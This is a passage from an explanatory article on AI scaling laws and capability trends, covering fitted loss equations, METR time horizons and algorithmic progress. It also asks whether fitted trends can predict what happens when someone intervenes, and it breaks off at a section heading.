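# Whether AI scaling laws and capability trends are fixed or can be changed

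## What is a scaling law, and how does it differ from a trend over time?

A scaling law is a fitted equation that gives an AI model's performance as a function of its size and the amount of computation and data used to train it. A capability trend is a line through the performance of the best AI systems over time. The evidence for a scaling law comes from experiments in which researchers choose the inputs and measure the result, whereas the evidence for a trend is a record of whatever companies released, and when. Forecasters extend both kinds of line into the future, and public debate often treats them as a single curve that AI development follows.

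### Compute, parameters, data and loss

The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, which learn to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in its training text. C, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

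Loss, L, is a score for a model's predictions, and lower is better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

Compute follows from the other two inputs. For each token of training text, each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

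C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper that today's language-model scaling laws build on. They trained Transformers, the network design behind most language models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that loss followed a power law in each input. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a corresponding constant. In their fit, every doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The proportions of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made very little difference. Each power law held only when the other inputs were not a bottleneck, so a developer who keeps adding parameters but trains on the same text gets less and less improvement from them.

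### The equation and a worked example

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put parameters and data into one equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is not fully predictable, so some loss remains however large the model is and however long it trains. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how fast it shrinks as N and D grow, while A and B set how large it is at a given scale.

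Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to the results of more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

These numbers depend on the particular set-up. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their constants depended on the vocabulary and on how the text was split into tokens. Researchers have also revised the numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes their parametric estimates. The published values still show how the equation works.

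DeepMind trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with nearly equal compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and well over four times the text. The table gives losses calculated from the equation, not measured, for both models and for a hypothetical third model with ten times Chinchilla's compute. The third model has about 3.2 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and about 3.2 times as many training tokens.

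| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from the data term, because the model was very large but trained on too little data. The equation predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla with about the same compute, and when DeepMind trained Chinchilla, it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The same equation applied to both models, and only the split of compute between model size and training data differed.

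The tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss from 0.247 to 0.175, a factor of about 0.7. The exponents alone give the same factor. If a developer always divides compute optimally between parameters and text, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and both reducible terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the second exponent is −0.0952/0.62, or about −0.15. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.15, or about 0.7, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by about 0.5. If the developer used the whole tenfold increase for parameters and none for text, the reducible loss would fall only to about 0.82 of its earlier value, because the data term would not change.

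Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has become a rule of thumb, but it is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss out of a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers often train smaller models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained.

### Capability trends

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Chinchilla's calculated loss is only 0.06 below Gopher's, yet it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, which is more than 7 points higher than Gopher. The equation does not predict that score. People who track capability over time therefore measure performance on tasks. The most cited measure of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit.

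*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The study includes 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script. The longest take many hours, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, though the researchers estimated the length themselves for 21 tasks. AI agents then tried each task about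 eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

For each AI system, METR fits a curve to these results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit finds the h and β that best match the system's record. This β is unrelated to the one in the loss equation. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025.

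The trend comes from separately fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the systems' release dates. For 2019–2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They suspected that growth had been faster since 2024, and later measurements support this.

The two steps are independent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is "entirely empirical". The method does not assume this growth and includes no theory that requires it to continue. Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal multiples of the horizon do not represent equal increases in difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI systems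 than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The other widely used trend is in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%, and scores at either end don't separate good models from better ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where the two are equal. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, the paper can estimate all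 the capabilities and difficulties together, using 1,324 scores. The index gives each model a single number and now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A single score also doesn't show specialisation, such as when a model is strong at code and weak at images. Epoch doesn't use dates or compute to estimate the scores, yet the frontier scores rise in a roughly straight line over time.

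### What a time horizon does not mean

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's study, addressed common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon describes how much human labour a task would take, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that a system has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of its results, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

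The individual estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR doesn't have enough long tasks to test still more capable systems, so it now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Differences between domains are even larger than these error margins. The tasks are mostly software and research, and in a follow-up METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires operating a computer by looking at its screen.

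A company cannot assume that AI systems can take over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI systems can take over, because the failures that remain may be harder for a person to repair. Kwa was also wary of long extrapolations. It is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean when no task in the suite involves working with other people. In one published forecasting model from the AI Futures group, changing a single poorly known parameter for how growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

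Kwa still defends the slope, or rate of growth. The tasks range in length over a factor of about 10,000, and a suite that is too easy or too hard shifts the estimates for all systems together, so the slope changes little. Forecasts also depend most on the slope. Kwa and colleagues estimated when a system would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours), starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. With a doubling time of 218 days, the date was 4.8 years after o1's release. It would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half the measured one, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long. But Kwa concedes that most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025.

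### Why the law is conditional and the trend is not

A scaling law has the form "if the inputs are X, performance is Y" and contains no dates. Hoffmann's equation gives the loss for a model of any size, regardless of when or whether a company trains it. To predict a trend over time from such an equation, a forecaster needs a second relation that describes how the inputs change over time.

The same scaling law can produce different trends over time, depending on how fast training compute grows. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that it has doubled every 6 to 10 months. On the compute-optimal path, with an exponent of 0.15, the reducible loss falls by about 19% a year if compute doubles every 6 months and by about 12% a year if it doubles every 10 months. If compute doesn't grow, the loss doesn't fall.

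Ho and colleagues make a similar distinction for capability. Their scaling law applies within a family of models built to the same recipe, where they assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The trend over time is the rise in capability across the frontier, which was about 0.55 units a year on their raw scale. This trend combines growth in compute with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. They estimate that with compute held constant, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. At the central estimate, a little under half of the yearly gain came from using more compute. They caution that their extrapolation does not model what drives the trend.

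METR's seven-month doubling in time horizons also comes from a period of enormous growth in inputs. The training compute of the leading language models rose at least ten-thousandfold between GPT-2 and early 2025, and the trend doesn't measure what happens when that growth stops. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the difference.

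### Three claims inside the word "fixed"

Someone who says that AI progress is fixed, or that the curves cannot be changed, may be making any of three claims. The first is that the relation between inputs and performance will stay as measured. Training experiments like those at OpenAI and DeepMind provide direct evidence about this. The second is that inputs will keep growing at their past rate, which depends on budgets, chips, electricity and data. The third is that no person, company or government can alter the path of development. Loss curves cannot establish this third claim because it is about institutions.

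One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, growth in compute could end because the chips or the money ran out, without anybody having decided to end it. The continued-growth claim would then be false, but the no-control claim might still be true. People easily take evidence for one claim as evidence for the others, particularly when all they see is a straight line on a chart.

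Suppose a case in which only the stable-relation claim is true. A company trains one compute-optimal model a year, each with four times the compute of the last, and Hoffmann's exponents hold exactly. The first model has a reducible loss of 0.25, and the next two have losses of about 0.20 and 0.16. A forecaster who extends the line expects 0.13 for the fourth. Before the company trains it, the government forbids any training run larger than the previous year's. The company complies, uses the same methods as before, and gets 0.16 again. The forecast failed because the government stopped compute from growing, but the equation still gives the correct loss for all four years if one enters the compute the company actually used.

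## Can developers change a scaling law through data, architecture and training?

Unlike the company in that example, real developers change their methods with almost every model. They select the training text differently, redesign parts of the network and add stages of training that the loss equation doesn't include. Most of these changes lower the loss at a given amount of compute but don't change the rate at which more compute reduces it. The move to the Transformer probably changed that rate as well, and researchers disagree about whether developers can change it again.

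### Exponent and offset

If a developer always divides compute optimally, the reducible loss follows a power law in compute:

reducible loss = k × C^(−a)

Here k is the offset and a is the exponent. The law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. A method that lowers the offset moves the line down, and a method that raises the exponent makes it steeper.

Suppose a new method lowers k by 10%. With a = 0.15, the developer would have had to roughly double the compute to get the same reduction in loss, because (1/0.9)^(1/0.15) is about 2. The method therefore roughly halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, in small training runs and in the largest.

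Now suppose a different method raises a from 0.15 to 0.18 but performs the same as the old method at some starting scale. Under the old method, a 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.25. The new method reaches the same loss with 10,000^(0.15/0.18), or about 2,150, times the starting compute, so it needs about 4.6 times less compute. This factor is the old method's increase in compute raised to the power 1/6, so it keeps growing with scale.

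| Increase in compute under the old method | Saving from a 10% lower offset | Saving from an exponent of 0.18 instead of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting scale) | 2.0 times | None |
| 100-fold | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 times | 4.6 times |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 times | 10 times |

A researcher who compared the two methods at the starting scale, or at ten times that scale, would prefer the one with the lower offset, but that method would be the wrong choice for a very large run.

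### How researchers revised the 2020 law

Published exponents have also changed because researchers corrected earlier measurements, not because developers changed the law. The best-known correction concerns how to divide compute between parameters and text. In one of the power laws Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.88, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that it grows roughly in proportion to C^0.5. With ten times the compute, the best model under the 2020 rule is 7.6 times as large and is trained on only 1.3 times as much text. Under the 2022 rule, both increase about 3.2 times.

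Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the difference to three experimental choices. They first copied Kaplan's set-up and got an exponent close to 0.88, then corrected one choice after another:

- Kaplan's team had left the network's last layer out of its count. This layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it accounts for a large share of the work in a small model. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.70.
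- The team had used the same warm-up for every model. Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the size of each adjustment is gradually increasing. It lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, which is far too long for a small model that needs little text. Correcting it gave 0.60.
- Tuning the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, gave 0.52.

All three choices had made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. Language models did not start to behave differently between 2020 and 2022. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the 2022 analysis and found that its advice on dividing compute still held.

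The 2022 paper had an error of its own. It used three methods to find the best division of compute, and the third, the equation for L(N, D), disagreed with the other two. The published constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the equation again:

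L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

They found two causes of the error. Hoffmann's team had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The team's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The early stop also explains why the paper's confidence intervals were so narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had done fewer than 500. The corrected equation gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods.

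The refit also changes the exponent for compute from 0.15, which Hoffmann's published values imply, to 0.18 (both are in the table above). A forecaster who used the uncorrected exponent to extend the line over a 10,000-fold increase in compute would overestimate the compute required by a factor of 4.6, even though no developer had changed anything.

In other set-ups, Porian's team found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 with the same tokenizer. At 0.093, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 19%, compared with about 30% at Hoffmann's published value. Language models have no single exponent, so anyone who calls the exponent fixed has to specify the text and tokenizer.

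### Attempts to change the exponent with better networks

The most extensive early evidence that the exponent resists change came from the Chinese company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues took large training sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and cut each into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. They then searched for the best model for every subset, which in total used the equivalent of about 50 years of computation on a single graphics processor (GPU).

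In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of training data. The exponents differed widely between fields, from about 0.07 for predicting words to 0.13 for translation and 0.30 for speech. Within a field they barely moved. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network, a design that reads text one token at a time, had the same exponent for word prediction to within about 1%. For predicting characters, a better optimiser lowered the error by about 5% but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better networks and optimisers shift the curve down without making it steeper. They had found nothing that changed the exponent, and suggested that later researchers try changing the data. (These exponents relate error to data, so they are not comparable with the 0.15 for compute.)

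All of Hestness's language models were recurrent networks. Gundlach and colleagues compared the most common recurrent design, the LSTM, with the Transformer that replaced it, and found that the Transformer's curve was steeper. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They also undid four improvements made since 2017 in a modern Transformer, such as better ways of encoding each word's position, and the exponent stayed almost the same. So a change of architecture can apparently change the exponent, but in these experiments only the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer did, and that was the largest architectural change of the past decade.

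This result has weaknesses. The networks had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on how to scale up LSTMs, and concede that better-tuned LSTMs might close part of the gap.

Changing the optimiser might also change the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied random-feature regression, a simplified model of learning that theorists often use. With data resembling natural language, ordinary gradient descent gave an exponent of 0.12, and an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss gave 0.31. That difference would be very large in a real language model, but Ramani and Jain leave open whether it would appear there, and they mention evidence that the advantage shrinks with scale. In experiments on language networks, Hestness's and Gundlach's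 teams each compared Adam, the usual optimiser, with plain gradient descent and found no change in the exponent, though neither team tested the optimiser that did best in the simplified model.

Theorists disagree about what sets the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that it comes from general features that nearly all current models share. They divide the reducible loss into three parts. The first comes from too little training and is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of softmax, the function that turns a network's output into probabilities. The second is inversely proportional to the network's width, because limited width forces the network to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The third is inversely proportional to the depth, because the layers do similar work and their errors average out.

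These three parts determine the exponent for compute. The number of parameters, N, grows with the depth times the square of the width, so if a developer enlarges both by the same factor, the width and depth terms shrink in proportion to N^(−1/3). The training term shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/3). Compute, C, is proportional to N × D, and the best division increases N and D by the same factor. Each then grows with the square root of compute, so the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−1/6). This exponent, about 0.167, is between Hoffmann's published value and the corrected one.

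On this account, the choice of data and the details of the architecture affect only the coefficients. Some of these details matter very little. For example, the ratio of width to depth can vary from 20 to 180 before the reducible part of the loss rises by 5%. Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three families of models and found good agreement, but they call the idea a hypothesis that needs more testing.

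Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent for models limited by data from two measurable properties of the text. One is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. The calculation has no adjustable parameters, and its result closely matched experiments on two collections of text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also links the exponent to the text. In its experiments, the exponent for data fell steadily as the text became more complex, from artificial sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of word pairs to real language.

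If Liu and Gore are right, developers would have to replace something as basic as softmax to get a steeper curve, whereas different training text might be enough if Cagnetta and colleagues are right. But a general-purpose model has to learn ordinary language, which limits how much its developer can change the statistics of the text.

### Choosing the training data

The most optimistic result about changing the exponent comes from data selection. Extra examples help less and less because most of them repeat what the model has already learned. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied data pruning, in which a developer ranks the examples by difficulty and keeps only the most informative ones.

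They began with theory, using one of the simplest learning systems, the perceptron, which separates examples into two classes. With randomly chosen examples, its error is inversely proportional to their number. If the developer always keeps the same fraction, say the hardest half, the error at first falls much faster, but the old power law then returns with the same exponent. To do better for good, the developer has to discard a larger fraction as the pool of examples grows. The error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, which is faster than any power law. (If the pool is small to begin with, it is better to keep the easiest examples, since the model has yet to learn the basics.)

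This depends on ranking the examples accurately. Sorscher and colleagues measured the ranking's error as an angle, with zero degrees meaning a perfect ranking. At 10 degrees, discarding more than about three-quarters of a large pool brought no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit was a little over half, and in both cases the power law returned beyond the limit.

The researchers then tested the idea on networks that classify images, using three standard datasets, and in each case error fell faster than a power law over part of the range. On ImageNet, the largest of the three, they compared ten ways of ranking the images. Most worked badly. The best let them discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, which is a useful but small gain in the offset. The exponential curve also includes only the examples the developer keeps, and the developer still has to collect and rank a much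 larger pool.

Later papers found limits to what data selection can achieve. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) found that methods that rank examples by a score generally fail when the developer keeps 30% of the data or less. Exponential improvement requires pruning that severe, so the paper concluded that these methods cannot beat the power law. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) showed that, for models trained on web data, the best cut-off depends on the compute budget, so the best selection for a small model can be wrong for a large one.

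One likely reason is repetition. A developer who filters strictly and then trains a large model has to reuse the remaining text dozens of times. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), this works worse in practice than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Liu and Gore are less concerned about reusing text because, in their theory, the number of training steps is what matters once the text is good and varied enough. None of these studies shows that pruning changes the exponent of a large language model.

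Better data still greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. Patel and Han chose one publicly documented model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the newest model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had recommended, about 9 billion tokens in all. The 2025 collection was filtered from a copy of much of the web, using a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

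Patel and Han warn that the advantage of good text may shrink for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also note that most of the collections draw on the same stock of web pages, so developers cannot repeat this improvement indefinitely.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually summarise all these improvements as a rate of algorithmic progress, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most cited estimate, based on 230 models, 103 of them Transformers. It found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year and 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

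Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by removing one innovation at a time from small models, but they could account for very little of it. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain altogether. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they couldn't test, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

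Most of the missing progress appears only at large scale. The Transformer has a steeper curve than the LSTM, so its advantage grows with compute. Extending the curves to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget in 2023, gives an advantage of a factor of 352. Hoffmann's better division of compute contributes another factor of 3.7, assuming that developers had been following the 2020 advice, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. The Transformer and Hoffmann's division of compute account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had credited the Transformer with a gain of only about seven times, although they noted that this might be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

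An annual rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a developer who adopts one more improvement, mixture of experts, and afterwards only adds compute. The developer's methods seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, which makes the rate of progress zero. Both calculations are correct. A measured threefold annual gain in efficiency can therefore include a large contribution from growth in compute, and a forecaster can't infer from it how much better next year's methods will be.

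Estimates also depend on how researchers measure performance. Patel and Han found a combined gain from models and data of 1.57 times a year, far below the 2.8 times found by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Patel and Han used benchmark scores, because the loss on one collection of text cannot be compared with the loss on another, and they worked at a scale where some improvements have little effect. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI says that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates can change them by close to a factor of ten, and that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers have clearly improved the offset a great deal since 2012, but nobody knows the yearly rate precisely.

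### Reinforcement learning and inference

The loss equation covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage in o3 as in its earlier model o1. Hoffmann's N and D don't measure reinforcement learning, so a model can improve greatly while its pre-training loss stays at the value the equation predicted.

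Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that was learning to solve mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

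R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of correct answers before this training, R is the share after using compute C, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how quickly the model approaches the ceiling, and the paper treats it as a measure of efficiency. With B = 2, a model makes 90% of its gain by three times C_mid. After that, more compute adds little unless the developer can raise A.

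Developers can raise it. Khatri and colleagues started from a standard recipe and varied one choice at a time.

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A different formula for learning from the model's attempts (the loss function) | Much higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Longer reasoning before each answer (up to 32,000 tokens) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
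| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating new attempts continuously during training | Efficiency |
| How to average the loss and rescale the rewards | Efficiency |

Larger batches and longer reasoning look worse in a short test and better in a long one, so a developer who judged them early would reject them. The choice of practice problems is harder to classify, because the paper lists it under efficiency, but dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling in one comparison.

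The researchers then combined the best choices into a single recipe, ScaleRL. When they switched one choice at a time back to its standard version, the ceiling hardly moved, and most of the differences were in efficiency. Even the more precise arithmetic, which had added 9 percentage points to the original recipe, made little difference to ScaleRL, although it still helped a larger model. The ceiling of a poor recipe is therefore easy to raise, and much of the gain comes from fixing faults. With a good recipe, the curve becomes predictable. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, the second half followed the prediction closely.

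The other input missing from the equation is inference compute, which a model uses when it answers a question. A developer can increase it by training the model to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pre-training compute. Every answer then takes more computation, which strengthens the case for training small models on a great deal of text. According to Patel and Han, developers of leading models now use up to 100 times as much text per parameter as Chinchilla's ratio recommends. They knowingly accept a higher loss than they could achieve with the same training budget.

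### The gap between loss and capability

Critics of scaling, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in 2024, have long objected that a law for loss doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. Patel and Han's experiments provide a small example. At their largest budget, the newer NeoX model design scored worse on the benchmarks than the 2019 design, despite a lower loss on unseen text. The benchmark scores are noisy, so this may be partly chance. But models trained on one collection of text, the Pile, also scored much worse than models trained on the older Reddit-based collection. Patel and Han suggest this is because the Pile includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, while the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

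The objection still holds for prediction, since none of the theories from 2026 converts a loss into a list of abilities. But it has been a poor reason to expect progress to stall. Around the time Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long a leading advocate of scaling, said that the age of scaling was over. The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* replied that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. Since then the leading systems have advanced beyond METR's longest tasks. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning. This supports the critics on one point, because forecasts of pre-training loss could not have captured those gains, but reinforcement learning is also a way of using more compute. It is less clear whether pre-training alone still brings good returns, which Redwood Research's *What's going on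 with AI progress and trends?* (2025) listed as an open question.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more broadly, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the relation between compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her earlier paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), asked whether bigger is always better. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises her evidence. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found the same pattern over two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

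These comparisons show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to capability, and that a fixed limit on size or compute will soon cover the wrong models. They are weaker evidence that scale has stopped mattering. Compute also depends on the amount of training text, and Chinchilla had already beaten a model four times its size by training on more text. The small models are also newer than the large ones they beat, so their developers had better data and methods, and a lower offset is enough to explain the better results. A fair test of scale would compare small and large models built with the same methods, and where researchers have done this, the larger models still perform better. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a much larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

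People who think that scaling still works can also point out that better methods complement compute rather than replace it. Patel and Han argue that research on model design was mainly valuable because it made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their measure of efficiency doesn't capture this. If methods were replacing compute, small developers should have gained about as much from them as large ones. In a more direct test, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved since 2012 by a factor of about 20 for a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, compared with thousands for one with a typical large budget of 2023. That estimate extrapolates from very small models across a roughly million-fold range of compute, and it is sensitive to the measured exponent of the LSTM.

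## Does a fitted trend show what would happen if someone intervened?

Gundlach and colleagues had to retrain old designs to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets, because the two had grown together. The same difficulty affects any trend fitted to past data. The trend may predict well while everyone carries on as before, but be wrong about what would happen if a government limited compute. Accurate predictions made when nobody intervenes are therefore only weak evidence that a trend can predict the effect of an intervention.

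Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND suggest in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that this is partly why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. Someone who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular decision would lower that to 10% or leave it unchanged. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how the expected date of human-level AI would change under different levels of investment. Answering such questions requires knowing what causes progress, which a good fit to past data does not establish.

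### The Lucas critique

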